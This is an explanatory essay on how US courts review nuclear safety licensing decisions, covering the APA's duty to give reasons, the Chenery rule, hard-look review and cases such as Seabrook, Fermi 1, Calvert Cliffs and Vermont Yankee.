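# Judicial review of nuclear safety decisions and the duty to give reasons

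## How a US nuclear safety decision is made, explained and taken to court

A commercial nuclear reactor in the United States needs a federal licence to operate. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued these licences until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, or "the commission") took over as regulator. Opponents of a licence can ask a federal court of appeals to review it. The judges consider whether the commission stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, but they do not decide for themselves whether the reactor is safe. Much of the law on giving reasons comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which sets how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Two Supreme Court decisions about nuclear power, Vermont Yankee (1978) and Baltimore Gas (1983), are landmarks in the law under the APA. Because the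 APA covers nearly every federal agency, they would also be relevant to an agency that had to approve an advanced AI system.

The commission acts mainly through rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, it writes a general rule, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. In adjudication, it decides a single case, such as one plant's licence.

### One licence, from application to court

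The Seabrook plant, on the coast of New Hampshire, went through the whole sequence. Judge Buckley (1991) recounted the later stages in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, writing for the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), which hears many challenges to federal agencies. Seabrook's owners, a consortium of utilities, used the same two-step system as nearly every US reactor now running, in which a company first gets a construction permit and then applies separately for an operating licence. The commission's technical staff checks the application for an operating licence against the regulations and writes a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing expert panel established by Congress, reviews the application separately and reports to the commission. Companies can now apply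 instead for a combined licence to build and operate. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1992) summarises the case in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the regulations for combined licences.

Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act lets anyone whose interest a licence may affect request a hearing. At Seabrook, the state of Massachusetts and two local anti-nuclear groups took part. Opponents must file specific, supported objections, called contentions, by an early deadline. A three-member licensing board decides which contentions to admit and then rules on those.

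The commission's existing rules narrow these hearings considerably. Massachusetts argued that the emergency plan could not protect the summer crowds on the beaches near Seabrook, and it offered four experts on the radiation doses that particular accidents would cause there. The board refused to hear them. The commission agreed, because its regulations already required every emergency plan to be tested against sixteen general standards, which drew on a range of possible accidents. Buckley's court accepted that explanation.

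In December 1988 the licensing board approved New Hampshire's emergency plan in a 141-page decision with findings on twenty-six contentions. In November 1989, in a 281-page decision covering sixty-two more contentions, it approved the utilities' own plan for the Massachusetts side, where the state had declined to take part in the planning, and authorised a full-power licence. Two days earlier an appeal board had sent four issues from the first decision back for more work. The licensing board went ahead anyway and explained eleven days later why none of the four was significant enough to hold up the licence. On 1 March 1990 the commission found this reasonable and let the authorisation take effect. The licence was issued on 15 March, and the opponents went to court.

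The commission abolished the appeal board in 1991 and now hears appeals from licensing boards itself. In 2004 it replaced trial-style hearings with less formal ones for most licence disputes. The route to court has stayed much the same. Under the Hobbs Act, challenges to final licensing orders go directly to a court of appeals and must be filed within sixty days. Only a "party aggrieved" may bring one, a limit the Supreme Court has recently enforced fairly strictly. The courts of appeals also review the commission's refusals to act against a plant when a citizen asks it to. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* argued for this reading of the Act in a case about a Florida reactor, even though the commission had held no hearing there, and the Supreme Court adopted it in 1985.

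### The safety finding and the environmental finding

A reactor licence requires two kinds of finding under two different statutes, the first of which concerns safety. According to Buckley, section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act allows the commission to license a plant only if it finds that the plant "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress set no numerical standard for "adequate". The commission's regulations require it to have reasonable assurance when it makes its findings. For instance, it will not issue an operating licence unless it finds reasonable assurance that people near the plant can and will be protected in a radiological emergency.

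The second concerns the environment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them, normally in a published environmental impact statement. It does not dictate the result, so an agency that has properly studied a harm may accept it and go ahead. A challenger who wins under NEPA therefore gets a better study, after which the commission may well issue the same licence.

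The same hazard can come up under both statutes, which makes them easy to confuse. Sabotage of a reactor is a safety matter, but in Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a dispute over a Pennsylvania plant, the question was whether the environmental study also had to cover it. The majority held that the commission had reasonably left it out. One judge dissented, arguing that an agency may not ignore a risk simply because it cannot quantify it. Most of the famous nuclear cases also concern environmental review. *Vermont Yankee* and *Baltimore Gas* were chiefly about how the commission had accounted for waste from reactor fuel when it weighed environmental effects, and the Supreme Court did not decide in either case whether a reactor was safe enough to run.

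### What the APA requires in writing

How much an agency has to write depends on what it is doing. For an ordinary rule, the wording of section 553(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires little explanation. The agency must consider the comments it has received and include in the rule "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Courts came to expect far more than that wording suggests, through a searching form of review called hard-look review.

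Section 557(c) applies to decisions that follow a formal hearing, one held "on the record" with evidence and a presiding officer. It requires findings and conclusions, with the reasons for them, on "all the material issues of fact, law, or discretion". This requirement led to the long opinions at Seabrook, where the commission held formal hearings on the contested issues. The section normally covers licences and similar cases, and applies to a rule only if another statute requires the agency to make that rule on the record after a hearing. It is less clear whether the section still binds the commission in every contested licence case. Since changing its hearing rules in 2004, the commission has maintained that the Atomic Energy Act does not require formal hearings for reactor licences, though its boards still write reasoned decisions.

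Under section 555(e), an agency that refuses a written application, petition or request must briefly state its grounds, unless the refusal is self-explanatory or merely affirms an earlier one. The duty is modest, but courts enforce it. In *Thomas B. Roelofs v. Secretary of the Air Force* (1980), the D.C. Circuit sent a former serviceman's case back to the Air Force and required it to state its reasons if it again denied him an honourable discharge.

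None of these three provisions requires an agency to give written reasons when it grants an application without a formal hearing, because it is not making a rule, holding an on-the-record proceeding or refusing an application. Its duty to explain may instead come from the statute under which it acts, as when the Atomic Energy Act makes a safety finding a condition of the licence, or from the needs of a court that must later review the decision.

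Courts conduct that review under section 706, which applies to both rules and licences. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Scope of review* (2011) gives as the first ground for setting aside an agency's action that it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under this arbitrary-and-capricious standard, courts in practice consider whether the decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. OpenJurist's *5 USC 706* lists other grounds, including action beyond the agency's statutory authority, failure to follow legally required procedure, and, in cases decided after a formal hearing, a lack of substantial evidence. The D.C. Circuit (1984), reviewing licences for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the arbitrary-and-capricious standard to define its own limited role and warned judges against using a licensing case to make nuclear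 policy.

A court will not overturn a decision just because the agency made a mistake. The last sentence of section 706, reproduced in FindLaw's *Scope of review*, requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", meaning that the mistake must have mattered. In the Diablo Canyon case, the judges found that the commission had wrongly excluded some evidence from the hearing, but they upheld the licences because the evidence would not have changed the assessment of the plant's safety.

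### The contemporaneous-reasons rule

Suppose the commission licenses a reactor because a backup pump meets a certain engineering standard, but the standard turns out not to cover that kind of pump. In court, the commission's lawyers argue that the plant could cool its core without the pump. Even if they are right, the court cannot uphold the licence on that ground, because the commission never made that finding.

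The rule comes from a dispute over company shares. Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise. While its plans were pending, its managers bought 12,407 preferred shares, which would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud and conceded that the managers had paid a fair price, but it approved the plan only on condition that they give up the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It explained that courts had long held people in positions of trust to such a duty.

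In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Frankfurter found no such duty in those precedents. The SEC's lawyers had by then a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that the SEC knew from long study of such companies how much harm this could do. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC could have relied on this argument. But the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order, and the Court had to judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

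He reasoned that Congress had given the judgment about fairness to investors to the SEC, so a court that upheld the order on a new ground would be making a judgment that belonged to the agency. Courts treat other bodies differently. An appeal court will affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* notes that the rule applies only where the agency had a choice to make, not where the law compelled the result.

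The SEC then reconsidered and reached the same result, but gave new reasons based on its experience and the purposes of the statute. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion, and Frankfurter now dissented. Murphy restated the rule and said it followed that an agency must set out its basis clearly enough that a court need not "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action".

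Justice Black had predicted this in his 1943 dissent. He complained that the Court was sending the case back so that the SEC could use more words, and warned that demands for detailed findings could sink agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". He was partly right, since the managers still lost after four more years of litigation. But the SEC had relied only on the precedents in its first order, whereas in the second it gave an analysis that a court could test, covering the powers that managers hold during a reorganisation and how they could use them to depress the share price.

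At Seabrook the rule worked against the regulator even though one of its own boards had already given the missing reasons. Opponents alleged that an emergency exercise in June 1988 had exposed serious gaps in staff training. The licensing board discussed the safety significance of the exercise at length, but the appeal board, which made the final ruling, declined to address that discussion. It rejected the contention mainly because the opponents had filed it late and without enough detail, and added briefly that further training could easily correct any weakness. Buckley refused to treat the licensing board's reasoning as the appeal board's. He also rejected the argument by the commission's lawyers that a later exercise had made the question moot.

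### Record, remand and vacatur

Courts test an agency's reasons against the administrative record, meaning the documents that were before the agency when it decided. Neither side can normally rely on a study completed afterwards.

The record usually also excludes what decision-makers said to one another. Opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant alleged bad faith and asked the court to read transcripts of the commission meetings that led to the plant's full-power licence in August 1984. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Deukmejian v. NRC*, the majority found the allegation too conclusory to justify reading them. Judge Wald would have read them in private, and her separate opinion in *Deukmejian v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* cited the plant's long history of problems and the stakes if the commission had got it wrong.

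If a court finds the agency's reasons inadequate, it remands the decision, which means sending it back to the agency for more work. The court may also vacate the decision, which cancels it in the meantime. A reactor must shut down if its licence is vacated, but it keeps running if the licence is only remanded for a better explanation.

To choose between them, courts weigh how serious the defect is, and so how doubtful it is that the agency chose correctly, against "the disruptive consequences of an interim change that may itself be changed". Lawyers call this the Allied-Signal test, after a 1993 D.C. Circuit decision. The same court had already used those words in a 1990 mine-safety case, and Buckley applied them to Seabrook in 1991. He saw no sign of continuing problems in the 1989 exercise, another full exercise had been due in December 1990, and closing the plant would have been "immensely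 disruptive". Seabrook kept its licences while the appeal board reconsidered.

Allied-Signal was about fees, not safety. Congress had told the commission to recover all its costs from the businesses it regulates, and the court reviewed how it had divided those costs among them. Judge Williams, who had also sat on the Seabrook panel, wrote the opinion. As the NRC later described the ruling, the court found two problems. The commission had exempted non-profit educational institutions from annual fees, partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers, without extending the exemption to other enterprises. The other problem was how it had allocated certain costs of low-level waste. The court left the fee rule in force while the commission worked on both problems, because vacating it could have meant refunding a year's fees with no way to collect them again. The NRC (1993) stopped using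 inability to pass on costs as a reason for the educational exemption, and no longer considered it for any other licensee.

Some judges doubt that courts may leave an unlawful agency action in force while the agency reconsiders it, because section 706 says that a court "shall" set aside unlawful action. Judge Randolph, the third member of the Seabrook panel, made that argument in a securities case in 1994. Another worry is that an agency has little reason to hurry if its rule is still in force. Daugirdas, in the *New York University Law Review*, cites research which found that a remand tends to reach an agency after it has closed its files on the rule and moved the staff to other work. The D.C. Circuit tried to guard against one form of this problem in a 1991 case that Daugirdas quotes. It left some pollution exemptions standing but told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider them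 afresh, with no preference for the ones already in place.

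## 1961 to 1976: from trust in the Atomic Energy Commission to hard-look review

The AEC's first contested licensing case under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 concerned a plant about 35 miles from central Detroit. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and equipment makers, applied to build what became the Fermi 1 reactor at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie. Fermi 1 was a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and would be the largest in the country. The AEC issued a construction permit that August without a hearing, as the law then allowed. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had been, in the Supreme Court's later words, "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run. Three labour unions objected, and the AEC held hearings for much of 1957.

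### The provisional finding on Fermi 1

The main dispute in the litigation was over one sentence, the AEC's Finding 22. In December 1958 the AEC found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could be built and operated at the site without undue risk to the public. In its final decision in May 1959, it added that it had this assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". It said it would want a higher degree of assurance before letting the reactor operate. It also admitted that nobody had positively established that a breeder of this type and power could operate without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of fission products. It expected research already under way to settle the question before the plant was finished.

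The unions won two to one in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Edgerton held in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960) that the Act required the full safety finding before construction began. He read the added phrase to mean that the AEC had found only that safe operation was likely enough to justify starting work, and he would not accept predictions about future research in place of a finding. Other passages in the AEC's decision sounded more confident, but he thought findings about such a project "should be uncommonly free from ambiguity".

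Edgerton was also troubled by the site. In 1957 the AEC had sent Congress a study estimating that a major accident at a large reactor could, in bad conditions, kill people up to fifteen miles away. About two million people lived within thirty miles of Lagoona Beach, and he held that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to put a reactor near so many. He also feared that once the company had spent the $44 million it expected to, the pressure to let the finished plant run might be irresistible. Judge Burger, the future Chief Justice, dissented. He could not believe that commissioners under oath would license a dangerous plant to rescue investors who had known from the start that they were taking a scientific gamble.

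In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, agreed with the unions that the AEC had to consider safe operation, and not just safe construction, before it issued a construction permit. But he held that it could be less certain at that stage. The AEC's regulations required a finding about the general type of reactor before construction, when some technical information was still missing, and a finding about the final design before operation. Brennan thought this sensible for a technology that was changing quickly, since engineers might solve a problem while building the plant. He gave weight to the AEC's reading of a statute it had been the first to apply, and to the fact that a joint committee of Congress had heard about the practice many times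 and never suggested a change. He found no requirement of "compelling reasons" in the Act or the regulations.

The unions did not dispute that substantial evidence supported Finding 22 as the AEC had worded it, so the Court did not need to weigh the engineering evidence. Brennan relied on the checks still to come: a complete hazards report, a public report from the advisory committee, another hearing if the unions wanted one, judicial review, and gradual increases in power with the AEC's approval at each step. The government and the company conceded that the AEC could not lawfully take the investment into account when it decided on the operating licence, and Brennan would not assume that it would do so anyway.

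Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this unrealistic. Once millions had been spent, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be the architect of a white elephant. He believed Congress had tried to prevent this. In 1954 Senator Humphrey had proposed an amendment because he feared that granting part of a licence would create pressure to grant the rest. He withdrew it when the senator managing the bill assured him that a construction permit and a licence were equivalent. Brennan took that exchange to be about notice and hearings, not about how sure the AEC had to be.

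Douglas returned to the point in 1974 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. He quoted a study which found that for power plants the conversion of a construction permit into an operating licence "has been automatic". His theory predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if the AEC had turned away bad designs early or made builders correct them along the way.

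Fermi 1 received its operating licence, and it started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium sheet blocked the flow of liquid-sodium coolant, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The sheet belonged to a safety feature that the designers had added late. The operators shut the reactor down, and no significant radioactivity escaped. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

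The accident does not show that the Court was wrong about timing. The reactor was running under an operating licence, so the AEC had already made the full safety finding that Brennan had let it postpone. Edgerton would have required that finding in the 1950s, when the AEC knew less about the design, and an earlier finding seems unlikely to have caught the loose sheet. Proving Douglas right would require evidence that the AEC had excused a known weakness because of the money already spent. The accident also does little to vindicate the AEC. The harm stayed inside the plant, as the safety finding implied it would, but one accident at partial power is weak evidence of how the building would have held up in a worse one.

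### Siegel and the AEC's broad powers

Seven years after the Fermi ruling, Bazelon sat on a D.C. Circuit panel that took a much more trusting view of the AEC. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident representing himself, objected to two reactors planned for Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of the city. He feared a bombing attack from Cuba during the decades that the plant would run. The licensing board let him take part in the hearing but, on the AEC's instructions, would not let him question witnesses about enemy attack. The AEC then turned its practice of ignoring such attacks into a formal rule.

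The Commission said it was not practicable to design a civilian plant to withstand the full range of modern weapons. It argued that defence was the job of the armed forces, and that the whole nation shared the risk if they failed. It also said that much of the relevant information was secret, and that a public hearing was the wrong place to discuss the rest. Siegel replied that the Act made "the common defense and security" a condition of every licence, and on an ordinary reading those words might well cover an air raid.

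In *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), Judge McGowan of the D.C. Circuit sided with the AEC. He took the phrase "common defense and security" in the Atomic Energy Act to refer to matters such as preventing the loss or diversion of nuclear material and keeping secrets from disloyal people. He described the Act as "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency and how little it prescribed about how to exercise it. Congress had wanted flexibility because nobody yet had experience of a civilian nuclear industry. If the AEC could reasonably treat a hazard as outside the licensing decision, it could also exclude evidence about that hazard from the hearing. McGowan also held that when the AEC made a rule, the Act required no hearing beyond the opportunity to submit written comments.

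The AEC had set out its reasons in a published order, and the court checked them against the statute but did not scrutinize them very closely. McGowan wrote as if the alternative to ignoring enemy action was to make every applicant prove that its plant was invulnerable, and he did not ask whether cheaper, partial protection against sabotage might be feasible. Appeals courts relied on his account of the AEC's powers as late as 1984 and 1992, according to Go Syfert, a service that tracks how courts cite earlier cases.

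### What changed in 1970 and 1971

NEPA gave opponents of nuclear plants a new ground for challenging licences, but the AEC was slow to apply it. Under rules the AEC issued in December 1970, a licensing board did not have to consider environmental factors unless someone raised them, and nobody could raise non-radiological ones, such as the heating of a river, in hearings announced before March 1971. Boards had to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met their environmental standards. If the AEC had granted a construction permit before NEPA took effect, it would not look at the plant's environmental effects until it considered the operating licence.

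In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a citizens' group opposed to a plant on Chesapeake Bay challenged four Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) rules on environmental review. Judge Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit rejected all four. He reasoned that an environmental study was no use if it accompanied the application but the people deciding the case never had to read it. The AEC itself had to weigh environmental costs against benefits at every important stage, whether or not anyone opposed the application. The AEC did not appeal and rewrote its rules, and the extra studies delayed licences by many months.

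Wright's ruling on the older construction permits comes close to Douglas's dissent. He would not let the AEC postpone its environmental review until the operating licence stage, because by then any change to the plant might be too expensive. The ruling can be reconciled with the Fermi decision. A safety finding sets a minimum standard, and the AEC can still refuse to license a finished plant that falls below it. An environmental study compares alternatives, such as a different site or cooling system, and most of these are no longer available once the plant is built. Wright still left the AEC to weigh environmental harm against the plant's benefits. If it had considered that harm in good faith, a court could overturn the result only if it was arbitrary or clearly gave the harm too little weight.

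The Supreme Court had meanwhile dealt with an agency that gave no reasons. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. The statute forbade this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary had made no written findings, and when opponents sued, his lawyers relied on affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. Justice Marshall held that the law did not require formal findings for this kind of decision. But he rejected the affidavits as after-the-fact explanations, which the Chenery cases had ruled out. He sent the case back to the trial court to review the full administrative record. If the record did not explain the decision, the court could call the officials to testify.

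That last option gives an agency a strong practical reason to write down its reasons even where no statute requires it, since Marshall added that judges should rarely question officials who had made formal findings at the time. Under the opinion, the inquiry into the facts should be searching and careful, but the standard of review is narrow, and judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. After a trial of several weeks, the court sent the Memphis case back to the Secretary, who could no longer say that there was no feasible and prudent alternative, and the motorway never crossed the park.

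The phrase "hard look" comes from disputes over broadcasting. Judge Harold Leventhal used it in 1969, but it is usually traced to his opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1970), which ended a sixteen-year fight over Channel 5 in Boston. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first awarded the channel to a company owned by a local newspaper. It then emerged that the company's Robert Choate had taken the FCC's chairman to lunch while the case was pending. In 1969, after more hearings and Choate's death, the FCC rejected its examiner's recommendation and gave the channel to a rival.

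Leventhal explained that the court had gone through the case with particular care because there had been improper private contacts, the FCC had overruled its examiner, and its policy on renewing licences was visibly shifting. A court should step in, he wrote, when danger signals like these suggest that the agency has not really taken a hard look at the main problems. If the agency has taken one, the court must uphold its decision even if the judges would have chosen differently. Leventhal upheld the FCC's decision. The phrase "hard look" originally referred to the agency's own examination of the problems, and the judges only had to make sure that the agency had done it. Lawyers later used the phrase for the court's scrutiny as well, and the Supreme Court applied a similar test in *State Farm* (1983). According to Go Syfert, the D.C. Circuit was still quoting Leventhal's requirement of "reasoned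 consideration to all the material facts and issues" in 2025.

### Bazelon, Leventhal and the science

Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed about how much a judge must understand about a technical problem to decide whether an agency has taken a hard look at it. They had already written separately in a nuclear case about the discovery that fuel pellets could shrink and become denser inside a working reactor. The AEC had let nine plants keep running while it studied this, and both judges declined to immediately overturn its order. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Friends of the Earth v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973), Bazelon suggested that in a less urgent case the AEC should hear experts with opposing views and allow some cross-examination.

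Their best-known exchange came in a case about leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". The EPA had concluded that lead from car exhausts posed "a significant risk of harm", especially to children in cities, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages over five years. But people also took in lead from food, and some children from old paint, and nobody could tell which source the lead in a person's blood had come from. Manufacturers argued that the statute required proof of actual harm.

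A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit agreed with the manufacturers, but the full court reversed it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Wright wrote for the majority that a significant risk was enough, and that a series of suggestive studies could support the EPA's conclusion even if none was decisive. He said that judges were not chemists or statisticians and had only to hold the agency to "certain minimal standards of rationality", but he then went through the studies at great length. Bazelon and Leventhal joined his opinion, and each wrote a separate one about whether judges should examine technical evidence this closely.

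Bazelon, joined by McGowan, thought judges should not evaluate the scientific evidence themselves. Judges without technical training can't reliably assess such evidence and may mistake a confident presentation for a sound one, but they do know how to give opposing sides a fair hearing. If a court requires an agency to disclose its data, answer its critics and let opposing experts challenge each other on important points, other scientists and the public can find the errors that judges would miss. The agency also keeps control of the policy, because the court never tells it which answer is right.

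A judge cannot decide what procedure is adequate without some idea of the substance. If opponents of a reactor want to cross-examine the agency's expert on emergency cooling, for example, this would help only if the cooling calculations are in doubt and questioning a witness is a good way to test them. An agency could also hold all the hearings a court might want and still reach a conclusion that its own evidence contradicts, and a judge who looked only at the hearings would have to let it stand.

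Leventhal argued that the law required judges to understand the technical decisions they reviewed. Congress gives agencies very broad powers, and courts have accepted this partly because judges can check that an agency stays within its statute and acts rationally. The APA requires judges to set aside arbitrary decisions, which they cannot do without understanding what the agency decided. They should therefore learn as much of the science as the legal question requires, and then show restraint. He thought no judicial review would be better than a pretence of it, because a court that approves a decision it has not understood gives the public false comfort. He had earlier suggested that appeal judges might have scientific aides.

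This is a strong answer to Bazelon's claim that judges should keep away from the evidence, but Leventhal had no clear way of telling when a judge had gone from understanding a decision to remaking it. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), he had sent back an EPA decision on car emissions after finding fault with how the agency predicted what manufacturers could achieve, and the EPA then gave them the extra year they wanted. The court may have caught a weak forecast, or judges with no engineering training may have preferred one forecast to another. *Ethyl* itself is not very reassuring, because the panel and the full court worked from the same record and reached opposite conclusions about whether the evidence supported the EPA, although they also disagreed about what the statute required.

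Four months after *Ethyl*, Bazelon wrote the D.C. Circuit's decision on waste from the nuclear fuel cycle, which the Supreme Court reversed in *Vermont Yankee*.

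## 1972 to 1978: Vermont Yankee and the bar on court-made procedure

The fuel-waste case that Bazelon decided in July 1976 began as an ordinary licence dispute. In December 1967 the AEC permitted the Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation to build a reactor at Vernon, Vermont. When the company applied for its operating licence, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected, and a licensing board opened a hearing in August 1971. NRDC wanted the board to consider what would happen to the plant's used fuel. The plan at the time was to reprocess such fuel to recover plutonium for reuse, and to store the remaining waste until it was no longer dangerous, which would take hundreds of thousands of years for some of it. The board refused to consider either the reprocessing or the storage.

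The AEC's appeal board upheld the refusal in June 1972. Bazelon set out the board's two reasons in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976). The board thought nobody could say which reprocessing plants would take the fuel over the reactor's forty-year life, or what methods they would use. It also thought the AEC should examine the effects of those plants when it licensed them.

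### The making of Table S-3

Opponents of any other reactor could raise the same objection. Since *Calvert Cliffs*, the AEC had been required to weigh environmental effects in every licensing decision. Murphy (1973) told the Administrative Conference, a federal body that studies how agencies work, that AEC licensing was "in severe crisis". Water-cooled reactors all produce much the same waste, so hearing the question again for each plant made little sense. In November 1972 the AEC proposed to settle the question for all of them by rule. Nobody in the later litigation denied that it could do so, and Bazelon agreed that a single proceeding would avoid needless repetition.

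The AEC proposed two versions of the rule. Under the first, licensing boards would not have to quantify the effects of reprocessing and waste disposal, because a staff study, the *Environmental Survey of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, had found them slight. Under the second, boards would include a fixed set of numbers in each plant's cost-benefit analysis. In April 1974 the AEC chose the second version, and the numbers became Table S-3. The table listed the effects of fuelling a model 1,000-megawatt reactor for a year, including 63 acres of land occupied temporarily and 4.6 acres permanently. A board that used the table did not have to discuss the subject further. The AEC called the effects "relatively insignificant" and saw no need to apply the table retroactively to Vermont Yankee.

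The AEC offered more than the notice and comment that section 553 of the APA required. It released the Survey and its background documents in advance, received written comments from more than forty people and organisations, and held an oral hearing on 1 and 2 February 1973. Participants could bring lawyers, a three-member board could question anyone who spoke, and the record stayed open for thirty days afterwards. But the AEC ruled out discovery, which would have let opponents demand documents and answers from its staff, and it did not let them cross-examine witnesses. The AEC later said that those who wanted a trial-style hearing had never explained what they hoped to prove.

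The Survey described most of the fuel cycle in detail but had very little on the most radioactive waste. The AEC filled the gap at the hearing with a twenty-page statement by Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC division responsible for building the storage facilities. Pittman described a kind of warehouse in which sealed canisters would sit in pools of water for up to a hundred years, until the government had a permanent site. He described the building in less than two pages and some schematic drawings, and gave no location, materials or cost. He said the waste would melt its canisters if the cooling failed, but he dismissed such an accident as "incredible". According to Pittman, if the pumps lost power, the water would take at least sixteen hours to boil, and operators would have about a week to stop it boiling away. He cited no studies for any of this, and the staff copied much of his statement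 word for word into the revised Survey.

Pittman also thought it very likely that research would show within ten to fifteen years that the waste could be stored safely and permanently in buried salt beds. He didn't mention why the AEC had just given up its plan to store waste in a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas. The AEC had found old oil and gas drill holes in the area, and a neighbouring mine had lost some 175,000 gallons of water underground.

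One member of the hearing board said that the staff had not documented its assumptions. The staff promised to try to do so and filed 56 more pages. Fewer than two of them dealt with waste disposal, and those corrected four small errors in Pittman's statement. The opponents had argued that no human institution had ever watched over anything for a thousand years. In its final statement, the AEC replied only that it had preliminary designs based on established technology and that the record was adequate. A year later the government shelved the warehouse as well. This came too late to be in the record, but it suggests that the opponents' doubts were reasonable.

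### The 1976 ruling

Bazelon first held that the AEC could not license a reactor without considering its waste. Vermont Yankee would produce about 160 pounds of plutonium waste a year, and he reasoned that once a series of reactors was running, it would be too late to consider whether to produce such waste. Unless the AEC dealt with waste properly in a general rule, its licensing boards had to consider it plant by plant.

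Turning to the rule, he wrote that courts were no better at designing procedures than at nuclear engineering and should not normally tell an agency which procedures to use. But they could examine the record to make sure that opponents had had "genuine opportunities to participate in a meaningful way" and that the agency had taken a hard look at the main questions. He found that the AEC had relied on vague assurances about waste and dismissed its critics, so he set aside that part of the rule as "capricious and arbitrary".

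Bazelon also listed steps the AEC could have taken, and without that list the case might never have become famous. The steps included informal conferences, document discovery, outside advisory committees, limited cross-examination and paying for opponents' research. He did not order any of them. He wrote that perhaps no combination would be enough, or perhaps the original procedures would do if the AEC ran them in a more sensitive and deliberate way.

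Judge Tamm agreed that the record was too thin but objected to the rest of Bazelon's opinion. He compared Bazelon's list to a multiple-choice test that includes "all of the above" and "none of the above". He would have asked only for the evidence behind Pittman's claims and, if the commission could supply it, deferred to the commission's judgment. He expected the commission to reach the same result whatever procedure it used. Bazelon answered that even then, Congress and the public would at least know where they stood. He also objected that Tamm's plan would allow Pittman to add new evidence without letting his critics comment on it.

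Bazelon quoted Judge Friendly, of the federal appeals court in New York, who had written that it made little difference whether a court sent a rule back because the evidence was inadequate or because the procedures had failed to produce enough of it. That is nearly true for the agency that loses, since it has to do more work either way, but the difference matters more to other agencies. They can learn to document their claims from a ruling that one agency's evidence on waste was thin, but if the court rules instead that a comment period and a two-day hearing were not enough, they cannot tell how much procedure the next court will want.

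### Procedure or record?

The Supreme Court reversed 7–0 on 3 April 1978. Rehnquist (1978), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, first had to work out what the lower court had decided, because the parties kept changing their accounts of it. NRDC argued that Bazelon had faulted only the record, not the commission's procedures. But less than three weeks after winning in 1976, it had asked the commission for cross-examination, discovery and subpoena powers, saying the court's order required them. The government had at one stage filed a single brief that gave both readings, one for the United States and one for the commission.

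Rehnquist admitted that the matter was "not entirely free from doubt" but concluded that the majority had struck down the rule because of the procedures. He pointed out that Bazelon found Pittman's evidence insufficient and then discussed procedural devices at some length. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978), published soon after the decision, found support for both readings. It suggested that Rehnquist had been "mixing apples and oranges", because Bazelon had said plainly that agencies choose their own procedures.

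NRDC's reading fits Bazelon's final order, which uses the language of the APA's test for unreasonable decisions. But Bazelon described the question as whether the procedures "were sufficient to ventilate the issues". He also wrote a separate statement repeating his view from *Ethyl* that judges do less harm by looking at procedure than by studying the science. Rehnquist seems to have understood Bazelon's aim fairly well, though he gave too little weight to the long passages about the evidence.

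### Section 553 as a ceiling

The Court's main holding was that courts generally may not require more procedure than section 553 does when an agency makes a rule. Rehnquist took this from two railway cases of 1972 and 1973. An agency may still choose to offer more, as the AEC had done.

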